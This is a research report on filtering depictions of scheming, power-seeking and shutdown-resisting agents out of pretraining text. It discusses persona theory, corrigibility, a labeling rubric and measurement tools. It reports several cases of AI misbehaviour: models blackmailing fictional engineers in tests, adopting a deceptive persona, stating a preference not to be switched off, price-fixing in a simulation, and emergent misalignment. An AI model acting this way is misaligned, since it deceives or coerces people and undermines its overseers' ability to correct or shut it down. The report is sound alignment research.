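# Removing depictions of goal-directed and power-seeking agents from pretraining text

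## The proposal and the reasoning behind it

Removing depictions of goal-directed and power-seeking agents from pretraining text is a proposed safety measure for large language models. Developers would remove passages in which characters scheme, grab power or resist shutdown, then train the model on the remaining text. Advocates hope that a model that sees little of this behavior will be less inclined to it. The measure is still mostly untried. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that removed depictions of both power-seeking humans and power-seeking machines, and the closest one removed text about AI.

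Here, an agent is anything a text presents as choosing actions to reach a goal, whether a person, an institution, an animal or a machine. Power-seeking means trying to gain or keep control over people, resources or one's own continued operation beyond what a task calls for. For example, a locksmith who opens a customer's door is an agent, and would also be seeking a small amount of power by keeping a copy of the key.

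### Pretraining and filtering

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text, called its corpus. The model receives the opening of a document and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word that actually follows becomes slightly more probable next time, and repeats this for trillions of words. Developers don't have to label the text by hand, so they can use almost any text. Common Crawl, one of the sources described in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is a non-profit snapshot of the web with billions of pages.

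Developers already strip navigation menus and boilerplate from pretraining text, and they try to remove some of the harmful, private or copyrighted content. Under the proposal, they would also discard documents that depict goal-directed and power-seeking agents, a criterion that is much harder to turn into a rule.

Such a filter usually relies on a classifier, a model that scores how likely each document or passage is to contain unwanted material. The developers choose a threshold and remove everything that scores above it. A lower threshold removes more of the unwanted material, but also more of the text they want to keep. Anthropic built a filter like this for harmful information. Its researchers scored every document in a corpus, removed those with high scores, and pretrained a model from scratch on the rest. They left open how precisely this can be done, because some scientific knowledge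 is useful to both malicious and legitimate users. Filtering out ambition and planning poses the same problem on a larger scale, because they appear in nearly every kind of writing about people.

### Why a text predictor learns characters

*The Persona Selection Model*, by Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), explains why a model needs some grasp of goals to predict the next word. Just as continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires some version of long multiplication, continuing a story requires some representation of the people in it and their goals.

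Marks and colleagues give an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning the model after pretraining and before any further training. Linda wants David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a vice-president's job. David has quietly wanted the same job for months, and in the finished passage he protects his own chances by writing her a lukewarm reference. Producing that text requires modeling what each of them wants and what David knows that Linda doesn't. Continuing a political speech or a quarrel on a web forum requires the same kind of modeling. Marks and colleagues compare the pretrained model to an author who has to understand the psychology of all the characters, and they call the characters it can play personas.

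The passage is also typical of the text a filter would have to classify. It is an ordinary office story whose plot depends on ambition and concealment.

### From the characters to the assistant

A base model will continue any document in any voice. To get a chatbot, developers put it through post-training, a later stage that uses dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and rewards the replies they prefer. The case for filtering joins this fact to the previous one:

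1. The corpus contains many agents that scheme, hoard power or resist shutdown, and a good many of the AIs in it behave this way.
2. In learning to predict that text, the model learns to play those agents.
3. Post-training picks out one character, the assistant, and refines it.
4. The model builds the assistant from the same material as the rest of the cast, so traits of the other characters may carry over, above all in situations that post-training did not cover.

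In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, made this argument about AI characters in particular. He wrote that if a powerful model learns to predict blog posts about how powerful models will have bad goals, it becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. He asked for increasingly expensive tests, starting with a dataset to measure existing models, then a small-scale comparison of remedies, then a large trial at an AI company. He later added a notice that the place to intervene is in training AIs, and that pessimists should keep publishing. Turner called the effect "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's news article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, but thought the mechanism was probably real.

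Marks and colleagues offer a more general theory, the persona selection model, in which each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. An assistant that knows it is an AI will therefore draw on the AIs in its training text, including HAL 9000 and the Terminator. When they began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a line about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, the model went on to name making paperclips, the stock example in writing about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged that particular goal. However, the opening line already implied a secret goal, so the test shows what the model draws on when it needs a villain's motive but does not prove that it had that motive beforehand.

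Cases in which nobody gave the model a villain's role are stronger evidence. According to Transformer, Anthropic reported that during training, Claude 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published research. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why* that science fiction is the most likely source of the expectations behind Claude's blackmail of fictional engineers in tests.

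The evidence that the assistant also picks up traits from human characters, not just AI ones, comes mainly from measurements inside models. Researchers can link some recurring patterns of internal activity, called features, to particular concepts. Marks and colleagues cite Templeton and colleagues (2024), who found features that respond strongly to text in which people are secretive or sycophantic. When the researchers artificially strengthened one of these features, the assistant became secretive or sycophantic too. Wang and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after narrow training on bad examples. The feature that most strongly controlled this change also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

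This is good evidence that the assistant shares internal mechanisms with the human characters the model represents, but weaker evidence for filtering the pretraining text. Both teams studied models already trained on ordinary corpora, and neither tested whether the assistant would behave better if depictions of goal-directed and power-seeking agents were left out.

### Where the chain may break

Turner's post cites a case in which a model said it preferred to stay switched on. An influence function, a method for estimating which training documents did most to produce a given output, ranked a script featuring HAL 9000 first. In a reply to the post, Bronson Schoen noted that the second-ranked document was a scene in which a man dying of thirst, too weak to crawl away, stares at a snake that is watching him. Schoen concluded that the model understands self-preservation without any help from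 fictional AIs. That is a reason to doubt that removing AI villains would be enough, and it seems to support a wider filter. But the man just wants to live and isn't seeking power in any useful sense of the term, and a filter that removed him would have to remove most stories about people in danger.

Raemon, another commenter, expected the effect to matter for early systems and fade later, because a sufficiently capable AI would work out the advantages of deception for itself. Raemon also wanted to use AIs to help align their successors, which requires knowing how alignment fails. TurnTrout replied that the worry was that text in which AIs deceive would strengthen a model's disposition to deceive, and that the aim was not to keep the model from knowing that deception exists. Much of the disagreement about filtering is over whether knowledge and disposition can be separated in this way in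 a trained network. If they can't, a filter can't remove the disposition without damaging the knowledge.

Text is also only one possible source of bad conduct. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) lists imitation of data, rewards that measure the wrong thing, and goals that generalize badly to new situations. A corpus filter acts directly on only the first. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks starting from random numbers have learned superhuman chess and Go without human games to copy, so goal-directed behavior can arise without characters to imitate. They are unsure how completely personas explain the behavior of today's assistants, and they think it plausible that the explanation will weaken as post-training grows.

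### Corrigibility as a motive

The idea has a particular appeal for people who want an AI to have corrigibility as its only goal. Corrigibility is the disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by the people in charge. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose models whose single overriding objective is to keep a designated human, the principal, able to understand, redirect and stop them. (Max Harms, who developed the strategy, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Ram Potham is an independent researcher.)

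The insistence on a single goal follows from an older argument about instrumental convergence. Almost any goal gives an agent reasons to survive, gather resources and keep the goal unchanged, since an agent that is switched off or rewritten will not achieve it. A model that has a second goal besides corrigibility therefore has a motive to protect that goal from correction. On this view, a drive that the model absorbed from its corpus competes with corrigibility, the one disposition its designers care about.

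Even a benevolent goal can compete with corrigibility. In Potham and Harms's example, a principal tells an agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent donates the unexpired cans to a food bank. They count this as a failure because the agent served an end other than the principal's control, though most readers would call that end kindness. The corrigibility argument therefore applies to any character with its own purposes, including generous ones, since any of them could in principle leave a trace that competes with corrigibility. Of all the motives for filtering, this one gives the strongest reason to remove goal-directed agents in general, rather than only schemers and tyrants.

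Potham and Harms report a mild form of the problem, in which pretraining leaves models with unhelpful associations for the word "corrigibility", such as long-term planning and balancing many parties' interests. They get around this by using an obscure synonym, "anapartistic". The training methods they describe include fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning and written constitutions, but not filtering the corpus, so extending their strategy to a filter is an extrapolation.

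If the drive to survive comes from having goals, deleting stories about survival won't remove its cause, and the filter will reduce only whatever part of the drive is imitation. Marks and colleagues also note that fiction rarely depicts characters who are comfortable with being switched off or modified. Filtering out characters who cling to life would not add any who don't. They recommend adding stories about admirable AIs, and cite a pretraining experiment in which extra descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AIs made the finished assistant behave correspondingly better or worse.

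### Three filters of increasing breadth

People who talk about filtering out bad agents can mean very different amounts of text.

An AI-only filter removes text about misbehaving AIs, such as takeover stories, research papers on deceptive models, and news coverage of both. Transformer's article notes that it would itself have to be removed. The filter keeps text about power-seeking humans, such as Roman emperors. The reasoning is that an assistant that identifies as an AI will model its behavior on AI characters first.

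A power-seeking filter removes depictions of power-seeking by any agent, human or otherwise. Its best support is the evidence that a model uses some of the same internal machinery for AI characters as for human ones, along with a prediction by Marks and colleagues that dangerous AI behavior will develop from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. A model can learn those traits from far more humans than machines. However, the filter could delete *Macbeth*, much political history and the case law on monopolies.

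An agency filter removes all depictions of goal-directed agents from the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues do not propose this, but one of their arguments could be used to support it. They take agency to mean, roughly, having preferences about the future, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about what one prefers. Pretraining on text about many different characters gives a model flexible machinery for doing this, and they expect post-training to reuse that machinery before building anything new. A model pretrained on text without agents would have little to reuse. But useful work draws on the same machinery. Marks and colleagues count as agentic both a coding assistant that searches files for the information it needs and Claude Opus 4.6 fixing prices with rival sellers in a business simulation. An agency filter has no obvious way to weaken the price-fixing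 without also weakening the coding. It would also remove Linda and David, most journalism and nearly all biography.

This report focuses on the power-seeking and agency filters because only they pose a serious risk to what a model learns about planning, strategy, history and economics. But nearly all the experimental evidence comes from the AI-only filter, and applying it to human agents assumes that text about scheming people affects a model much as text about scheming AIs does.

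### Clarke's proposal

The closest thing to a worked-out plan for a power-seeking filter is *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up* (Clarke, 2024), a course project. It proposes using an existing language model to examine a whole corpus for conduct that the developers specify in advance. Clarke's candidates include deception, manipulation, power-seeking and self-preservation, and they are not limited to conduct by AIs.

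The examining model scores each piece of text, for example from 0 to 100, for how likely it is to show the unwanted conduct. Text that scores above the higher of two thresholds is removed. If the score falls between the two, the model rewrites the text to remove the objectionable part while preserving the overall meaning as far as it can. Text below the lower threshold stays unchanged. Clarke proposes rewriting to avoid losing valuable material, and it might work well enough for fiction, where David could simply tell Linda that he wants the job himself. It works badly for history. If a rewritten account of a coup had the generals ask permission, it would be false, and a model that learned from it would be wrong about how coups happen.

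Clarke estimated that processing 500 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) would cost $187,500, about 4.3 percent of the estimated $4.3 million cost of training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. At the prices Clarke used, this covers one pass in which the examining model writes as many tokens as it reads. Clarke's figures make the scoring look affordable, at least for a corpus of that size, but *AI Deception* describes this sort of curation as often prohibitively expensive at scale. Revising the definition would probably cost more than the scoring, because the developer would have to pretrain again, and Clarke concedes that this is impractical for every new value.

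Clarke also acknowledges that filtering could weaken useful abilities. A model that has never seen deceptive language may be bad at spotting it. Clarke quotes a 2023 study of toxicity filters, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, in which the most heavily filtered models generated the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognizing toxic text.

Clarke ran out of time and trained no model, so it is unknown whether the plan improves a model's conduct. The post includes sample code for scoring and revising deceptive text, with prompts that Clarke describes as deliberately minimal. It also proposes an experiment that would train two copies of a small model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, one on raw web text and the other on the curated version, and compare them on tests of manipulation and general language ability. Models of that size can barely write a story with a coherent plot,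 so finding no difference would be weak evidence against the plan. Clarke also had yet to write clear definitions and examples of each behavior, which the examining model needs to score text.

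## Deciding which depictions of agents to remove

A classifier learns from labeled examples, so it can't be clearer than the instructions given to the labelers. Suppose a developer asks two people to mark "power-seeking" text without further guidance. One flags the story of Linda and David because David undermines a rival. The other passes it because people compete for jobs every day. A classifier trained on both sets of labels will learn some blend of the two opinions, or perhaps just that text with words like "throne" and "coup" is often flagged. If it then removes a history of the Swedish monarchy, nobody can tell whether that was a mistake without a written definition of what it should remove.

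Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, observed that machine-learning researchers commonly appear to jump straight from a broad idea to an instrument for measuring it, without first defining it. A longer version by Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), *Position*, borrows a remedy from social scientists, who have been measuring contested concepts such as democracy and ideology for more than fifty years. Researchers start with everything people might mean by a term and narrow that to one explicit definition, tied to things a reader can observe. They then write annotation guidelines or train a classifier, and only after that do they measure. The running example is text that demeans social groups. Wallach and colleagues choose particular groups, look to linguistics and psychology for observable patterns, such as equating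 a group with an animal or a disease, and then decide who will count the patterns.

Keeping the definition separate from the classifier makes it easier to see what a disagreement is about. A historian who objects to a definition that covers Bismarck doesn't need to know how a classifier works. If the classifier misses *Macbeth*, an engineer can fix it without reopening the question of what power-seeking is. For a corpus filter, the definition has to specify which documents should be removed, known as target documents.

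### What makes something an agent

The broadest definition would cover every agent. Philosophers usually explain agency through beliefs and desires. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), for example, defines an intentional agent as an entity that can act in a goal-directed way based on such states. This leaves open how to tell whether something has beliefs and desires.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's answer is a method of prediction called the intentional stance. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett describes how an observer treats a thing as rational, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. In his view, a thing really has beliefs and desires if this method reliably predicts much of its behavior, and there is nothing more to having them.

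The method works on people "almost all the time", but Dennett also applies it to clams that stay shut until they are convinced the danger has passed, chess computers that don't want to lose a rook, thermostats, and apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician protecting a pump from lightning can also reason about what the lightning "wants". To avoid counting everything as an agent, Dennett excludes cases where attributing beliefs doesn't improve our predictions. We already know that a lectern will stay put, so it doesn't help to say that it believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there.

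Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree:

- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.
- Affordances are the actions open to the agent. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant and have none.
- Goal-directedness is preferring one outcome to another. A chess program has it because it prefers winning to losing.

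They argue that an AI needs all three to be dangerous, and they propose building systems that lack goal-directedness and have very limited affordances.

This is a workable way to design a machine, but it hardly narrows down which texts to remove. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) illustrates agency with someone who wants to travel to New York, buys a flight, double-checks the departure time and gets up early to pack. That traveler is easy to predict from the intentional stance and has all three of Bengio's parts, as does nearly every person in a novel, a news story or a recipe blog. Carlsmith's argument about dangerous AI adds a stricter requirement, strategic awareness, which means having a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining and keeping power would bring about. This requirement excludes the clam and the apple tree, but not David, who understands what a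 vice-president can do.

Developers also can't use grammar to narrow the search, for example by looking for the subjects of active verbs, because those subjects can be inanimate objects. In *Syntax and Semantics Meet in the "Middle"*, Tjuatja, Liu and colleagues (2023) use test sentences in which a hammer breaks something and therefore takes the agent role. They follow the linguistic view that agents and the things acted upon lie at opposite ends of a continuum, with no sharp boundary between them.

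Because of instrumental convergence, a definition that flagged every agent with a use for power would also flag almost every agent.

Labelers can decide whether a text presents something as an agent without settling whether real AI systems have beliefs or desires. Critics of AI agency argue that an algorithm leaves no room for real beliefs, while *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) uses the intentional stance to describe AI systems without taking a position on their minds. HAL 9000 counts as a depicted agent even if no real computer could want anything.

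### Five ways to narrow the definition

The most literal reading of "power-seeking" is wanting power for its own sake. This covers Macbeth and a colonel who stages a coup with no program beyond running the country. Unfortunately, it also covers a girl who runs for class president because she likes being in charge. A more serious problem is that it excludes agents who seek power because it helps them reach other objectives, which is how Carlsmith expects dangerous AI systems to behave. An AI that disables its off switch to keep making paperclips doesn't want power for its own sake, and neither does a minister who suspends elections to finish a railway. A filter that kept both depictions would miss the behavior that worries safety researchers most.

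A filter based on the agent's methods, which flags deception and coercion, would catch the minister and probably the paperclip maker. It would also catch surprise parties, poker, undercover policing and courts that send thieves to prison. It would miss a company that buys up its competitors one at a time for a fair price, or an AI that is given more of an office's decisions every year because it makes them well.

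Deception is also hard to establish from a text. If a finance minister tells parliament that the treasury is full when it is empty, that is a lie only if the minister knows the truth. A novelist can report what the minister knows, but a journalist often can't. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we are fairly sure what it wants. Researchers still dispute what a language model wants, if it wants anything. A factual report about a supposedly deceptive AI may therefore be harder to label than a novel about one.

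People who want AIs to be corrigible would probably flag depictions of resistance to oversight. But a filter that relied on this alone would remove narratives of escaped slaves, testimony from whistleblowers and stories about teenagers sneaking out of the house. It would keep chronicles of absolute monarchs, who have no oversight to resist. An escaped slave and an escaped AI both evade someone who claims the right to control them. Distinguishing them requires judging that the slaveholder had no such right and the AI's operators do. Most people would agree, but this is a moral judgment, and the definition of what to remove has to state it.

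Flagging only non-human agents avoids most of these judgments. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the closest existing experiment, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a single category for discussion of misaligned AI and broad examples of intelligent non-human entities in conflict with humans. They labeled 529 documents by hand and put 230 in this category. The category is comparatively easy to apply, but it is broad enough to include the wolf in "Little Red Riding Hood" about as readily as HAL 9000.

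The word lists that Tice and colleagues used to approximate the definition are broader still. They flag any document that contains both a term such as "robot" and a term from any of several negative lists, one of which includes "goals", so a report on a robot soccer match would probably be removed. The flagged documents include coverage of a public session on the ethics of military AI and a podcast whose guest predicts that humans would fight any equally intelligent species until one side lost. Tice and colleagues chose to accept many false positives, meaning documents removed by mistake, because they were studying whether text about AI affects a model, not building a commercial filter.

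Labelers also need a rule for companies and governments. Carlsmith counts nations and corporations as human because they consist largely of people, but adds that this doesn't necessarily make them harmless. A labeler could reasonably do the same, at least for fictional companies that still have people in them.

The larger problem with a non-human criterion is that a model may pick up bad conduct from human characters too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the study of GPT-4o by Wang and colleagues, also examined OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini after training that rewarded incorrect advice. The model sometimes took on other personas in its written reasoning. One was "AntiGPT", which is at least nominally a machine, but another was a "bad boy", a term for a human character.

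Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of such personas. They further trained four downloadable models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, which made the models misbehave on unrelated questions too. They then identified internal features that this training had strengthened. Strengthening one of these features in a well-behaved model produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. Most of the features that had this effect involved pursuing power and control and treating ethical constraints as obstacles. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the text that activated the features most, they repeatedly found narratives about villainous characters, domination and harmful agency. This category is much wider than stories about AI, which supports defining the depictions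 to remove by the agents' conduct.

The last possible criterion is the text's attitude. A filter using it would remove praise of tyrants and keep criticism of them. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, draws a similar distinction for other kinds of harm, sorting web pages into "safe", "topical" and "toxic". A topical page discusses a harm neutrally or critically, such as an encyclopedia article on riots, while a toxic page promotes it. Topical pages made up 3.4 to 10.6 percent of the web corpora the researchers analyzed and toxic pages 2.1 to 4.1 percent, so a filter that confused the two could discard a lot of neutral discussion.

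Whether a text approves of what it describes is hard to judge in news reports. When Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4o apply their categories, it found 87 percent of the toxic sexual pages but only 61 percent of those promoting hate or violence. They attribute the lower figure to pages that report a hateful or violent incident without endorsing it. News of a coup would be hard to classify for the same reason.

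A filter for approval would miss the texts that prompted the proposal, even if it detected approval perfectly. Turner was worried about blog posts predicting that powerful AIs will have bad goals, whose writers strongly disapprove of such AIs. Shakespeare doesn't endorse regicide either, but a model that learns to continue *Macbeth* still has to produce Macbeth's reasons for it. The filter would, however, flag a patriotic account of a resistance movement that lied to an occupying army.

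### Depicting, explaining and acting

Texts also differ in whether they depict an agent, explain how agents behave, or are themselves an agent's acts. A novel about a swindler shows what a particular character does, while a textbook chapter on fraud describes what swindlers in general do and why it works. A phishing email is an act of fraud. Advertisements and manifestos are also acts, because their authors wrote them to get readers to do something.

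These differences could affect what a model learns. To predict the next word of a phishing email, it has to write as the swindler and address the reader directly, much as a chatbot does, whereas to predict the chapter on fraud it has to write as an economist or a criminologist. Bengio and colleagues rely on a similar distinction when they propose an AI that explains and predicts dangerous agents without being one. However, their proposal uses a different training method, and ordinary pretraining may not separate explaining an agent from acting as one so clearly.

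Vetter and colleagues provide some evidence that a text's form matters as well as its subject. Further training on the villainous web documents their search had found didn't reliably cause broad misbehavior in models. But when a language model rewrote the same content as pairs of instructions and responses, training on those pairs did cause it, even in other models. The pairs had both the format of a conversation and the phrasing of a language model, so the experiment can't show which difference was responsible. It also tested only brief additional training, and pretraining uses vastly more text.

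For text about people, firms and states, it seems right to remove depictions and acts but keep explanations, which preserves most of economics and political science. Text about AI is harder to sort. A statement that advanced AIs tend to deceive their makers is an explanation, but a model that identifies as an advanced AI could treat it as a description of itself. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned statements of fact during training and then acted on them in other contexts. This is a reason for an AI-only filter to remove explanations too.

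### A definition and ten cases

None of the five criteria works alone, but a combination works better. A power-seeking filter could target documents that spend a substantial part of their length depicting or carrying out a particular agent's attempt to gain or keep control beyond its role by deceiving, coercing or evading people entitled to stop it. This would include documents in which the agent is human and documents that condemn the agent.

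The phrase "beyond its role" excludes a girl who runs for class president and a court that jails a thief from the definition, and "entitled to stop it" excludes an escaped slave. The definition still misses anyone who gains control openly and with permission, such as a company that buys all its competitors. A definition that covered such cases would also cover most successful businesses and every elected government, so it is probably better to accept the omission.

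Here is how the definition applies to ten kinds of text. The second column lists the single criteria that would have flagged each one.

| Text | Single criteria it meets | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Macbeth* | Power as the goal, deception and coercion, resisting oversight | Target | Macbeth murders his king to take the crown and has others killed to keep it. |
| A biography of Bismarck | Deception and coercion, resisting oversight, sometimes approval | Target in part | Bismarck collected taxes for years without a budget approved by parliament. The chapters on health insurance depict ordinary government. |
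| A founder's memoir | Approval, sometimes power as the goal | Usually keep | Raising money and outselling rivals is a founder's job. A chapter about misleading the board to avoid dismissal would qualify. |
| A union's strike plan | Coercion, approval | Keep | The plan is an act, and it puts pressure on an employer. But the workers are openly withholding their own labor, which is theirs to withhold. |
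| A survival story | Usually approval | Keep | A stranded climber who wants to live isn't trying to control anyone. |
| Chess commentary | Deception, and a non-human agent if a computer is playing | Keep | Traps and threats are part of the game, and the winner controls nothing once it ends. |
| A textbook firm maximizing profit | None, if firms count as human | Keep | The firm is a device for explaining prices, and no particular company does anything. |
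| A paper on deterrence | Coercion | Keep | The paper explains when threats between states work. A long narrative of one crisis would need separate scoring. |
| "The gene wants to spread" | Non-human agent, if taken literally | Keep | "Wants" is shorthand. Some genes become more common because their carriers leave more offspring. |
| A novel about an AI that escapes | Non-human agent, deception, resisting oversight | Target | The AI deceives its operators and puts itself beyond their control, even if readers are on its side. |

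The definition treats the climber and the escaping AI differently, although both want to go on existing, because they are entitled to different things. People don't need permission to stay alive, but an AI that prevents its operators from switching it off has made a decision that belonged to them. Someone who thinks an AI could have a right to continue existing would need to change the definition.

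Bismarck is the hardest case. His conduct in the constitutional conflict of the 1860s meets every part of the definition, and so does his editing of a telegram in 1870 to provoke France. Removing accounts of these events would leave a model less able to explain German unification. Exempting all nonfiction from removal would keep these accounts, but it would also keep the memoirs of dictators and any truthful report of an AI that deceived its developers. Historical value is better treated as a separate reason for keeping a document, so that a developer can see how much power-seeking remains in the corpus and why.

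### A labeling guide

A yes-or-no label hides most of this reasoning. If a labeler marks the Bismarck biography "yes", nobody can later tell whether the deception, the coercion or the constitutional conflict decided it. Wallach and colleagues recommend measuring several observable indicators and stating in advance how to combine them. Mendu and colleagues do something like this in their classifier, which gives each page a separate label for each of five kinds of harm. Clarke's plan of scoring each kind of conduct from 0 to 100 is also graded, but two labelers can't easily agree on the difference between a 60 and a 70. A four-point scale with a description of every point is easier to apply:

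| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: does anything choose actions to reach a goal? | No | Only by reflex or as a figure of speech | Yes, with little planning | Yes, with a plan of several steps |
| Control: what does the agent try to gain or keep? | None | Only what its role allows | Some control beyond its role | Lasting control of an organization, a state or its own shutdown beyond its role |
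| Means: how does it go about this? | Openly and with permission | By bluff or pressure within accepted rules | By deception or coercion outside those rules | By violence or prolonged deception |
| Oversight: how does it treat people entitled to stop it? | Accepts them, or none are involved | Objects openly | Evades them | Disables or removes them |
| Approval: how does the text present the conduct? | Condemns it | Reports it neutrally | Sympathizes | Celebrates it |

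The labeler also records two attributes whose values have no natural order: the kind of agent (a person, an institution, an AI or something else) and whether the passage depicts, explains or is an act.

A power-seeking filter removes a passage that scores at least 2 for control and at least 2 for either means or oversight, unless the passage is an explanation. An AI-only filter could apply the same thresholds to passages about AIs and remove explanations too. An agency filter would require only a score of 2 for agency. The approval score doesn't remove anything by itself, but a developer can use it later to test whether passages that celebrate a tyrant affect a model differently from passages that condemn one. All three filters use the same labels, so a developer can switch between them without having the documents read again.

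A single point on the control score can decide whether the story of Linda and David is removed. David's misleading reference scores 2 for means. The story is kept if the labeler thinks he is just competing for a promotion and scores control 1, but it is removed if the labeler thinks that blocking Linda gives him a say over her career that no colleague should have and scores control 2. A developer who wants to keep stories of office intrigue can require a 3 for control, which keeps this one and still removes Macbeth.

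Mixed documents need further rules:

- Score passages of a few hundred words, after reading enough of the surrounding text to know who is speaking. Treat the whole document as a target if at least a quarter of its passages qualify. Below that, flag only the passages. The exact fraction matters less than using the same one every time.
- Score the conduct in the passage, whatever the character does elsewhere. Macbeth greeting his dinner guests gets a low score until the ghost arrives and he starts covering up a murder.
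- Classify quoted text by the document around it. A manifesto posted on its author's website is an act, but the same manifesto quoted in a history book is part of a depiction.
- If a passage leaves unclear whether a speaker knew that a statement was false, score it as a mistake and mark the passage as uncertain.
- To identify a figure of speech, rewrite the sentence without words like "wants" and "tries". "The gene wants to spread" survives this easily. An account of Macbeth's plans would lose its explanation of what he does next. This is a practical version of Dennett's point about the lectern.

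The guide should also include worked examples, especially of texts that look like targets but aren't, such as the strike plan and the chess commentary. Wallach and colleagues advise testing guidelines on a small sample to find ambiguities before the main labeling begins. Mendu and colleagues had two experts label 491 pages independently, then used the pages they disagreed on to refine the instructions.

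### Whether the line is arbitrary

A critic could say that this precision conceals choices that someone else would make differently. These include specifying a quarter of the passages rather than a third, and deciding what a founder's role allows or which rebels were entitled to rebel. Even whether a system is an agent is open to dispute. *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that the answer depends on who is looking.

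One answer is that a filter only needs a definition that labelers apply consistently, even if it is arbitrary. Legal drinking ages are also arbitrary, since alcohol doesn't become safe on a person's eighteenth or twenty-first birthday, but a fixed age can be enforced, and researchers can compare the effects of different ages. Similarly, if labelers agree on which documents meet a definition, a developer can count what the filter removes, train a model on the rest, then change the definition and repeat. Dennett makes a related point about the intentional stance, which people are free to adopt or not, though how well it predicts is an objective fact. The same is true of a developer's choice of definition and the resulting filter's effect on a model.

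I think this answer is right about numbers like the quarter, which a developer can adjust after seeing the results. It is less convincing about entitlement, because a stable line can still be biased. Labelers who learned the same national history may agree that their own country's revolutionaries were entitled to rebel and that another country's were not. Their labels would look reliable, but the training text would keep coups mainly from the countries whose rebels they admire. Recruiting labelers from several countries would expose some of this bias, but the labelers would disagree more often.

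Stability also can't show that a rule removes the right text. A rule that removed every document with an even number of words would be perfectly stable but would do nothing for safety. Wallach and colleagues therefore treat validity, or whether an instrument measures what it is supposed to, as a separate matter that needs its own evidence. For this filter to be valid, its definition would have to pick out the text that makes a model more inclined to seek power. The web documents that Vetter and colleagues found seemed to be exactly that kind of text, but further training on them had no reliable effect.

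## Measuring agency and power in text

A developer applying a labeling guide to a whole corpus might first look for an existing tool. Psychologists, sociologists and computational linguists have scored text for agency and power for decades, mostly to study gender stereotypes, mental health and political leaders. Their tools range from lists of verbs to small language models, and in 2026 researchers ran such models over millions of passages from a pretraining corpus. But nobody built these tools to find schemers, and "agency" means something different in almost every one.

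### How researchers measure agreement

An instrument that imitates human judgments is only as good as those judgments, so it matters how often people agree on them. The share of cases in which two labelers choose the same label is a misleading measure of agreement when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose two people read the same 100 passages and each flags 10 as power-seeking, with only five passages in common. They agree on 90 passages, the five they both flagged and the 85 that neither did, but each flagged only half of the passages that the other did.

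Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

In the example, the labelers disagree on 10 percent of the passages. If their labels were all shuffled at random, the labelers would disagree on about 18.1 percent, so alpha is 1 − 10/18.1, or about 0.45. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. On a scale from 1 to 5, researchers usually count a gap of three points as a bigger disagreement than a gap of one. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, suggested relying on data only when alpha is above 0.8 and drawing tentative conclusions when it is as low as about 0.67.

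### Scoring verbs

The crudest measure of agency is grammatical. *The gender agency gap in fiction writing (1850 to 2010)* defines a character as having agency whenever that character is the subject of a clause and another character is the object, as in "A kisses B". "A believes B" counts equally, so a filter built on this measure would flag nearly all fiction.

Sap, Prasetio and colleagues (2017), in *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films*, scored verbs for the agency and power they imply. Three crowdworkers rated each of about 2,000 verbs as implying high, moderate or low agency in its subject. For 1,700 verbs, the workers also judged whether the subject or the object had more authority. For example, someone who implores a tribunal to show mercy has less power than the tribunal, while someone who demands mercy has more. The workers saw placeholders instead of names, as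 in "X rescued Y", to avoid bringing gender stereotypes to mind.

Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020), in *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization*, distinguish scores for agency, which is control over oneself, from scores for power, which is control over others. In their example, "searched" implies high agency in its subject and "waited" implies low agency. "Attack" and "praise" both imply high agency, so the agency score doesn't measure whether the conduct is harmful.

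Agreement among the crowdworkers was poor, with an alpha of 0.34 for power and 0.27 for agency. Two workers chose the same label for only 56 percent of the power judgments and 51 percent of the agency ones. But they rarely chose opposite labels, and agreement rises to 96 and 94 percent if a moderate label counts as agreeing with either extreme. Sap and colleagues attribute the low alphas partly to skewed labels. About 78 percent of the verbs were labeled high agency, and 73 percent gave the subject more power than the object. Because high agency is so common among English verbs, it is nearly useless for picking out unusual documents.

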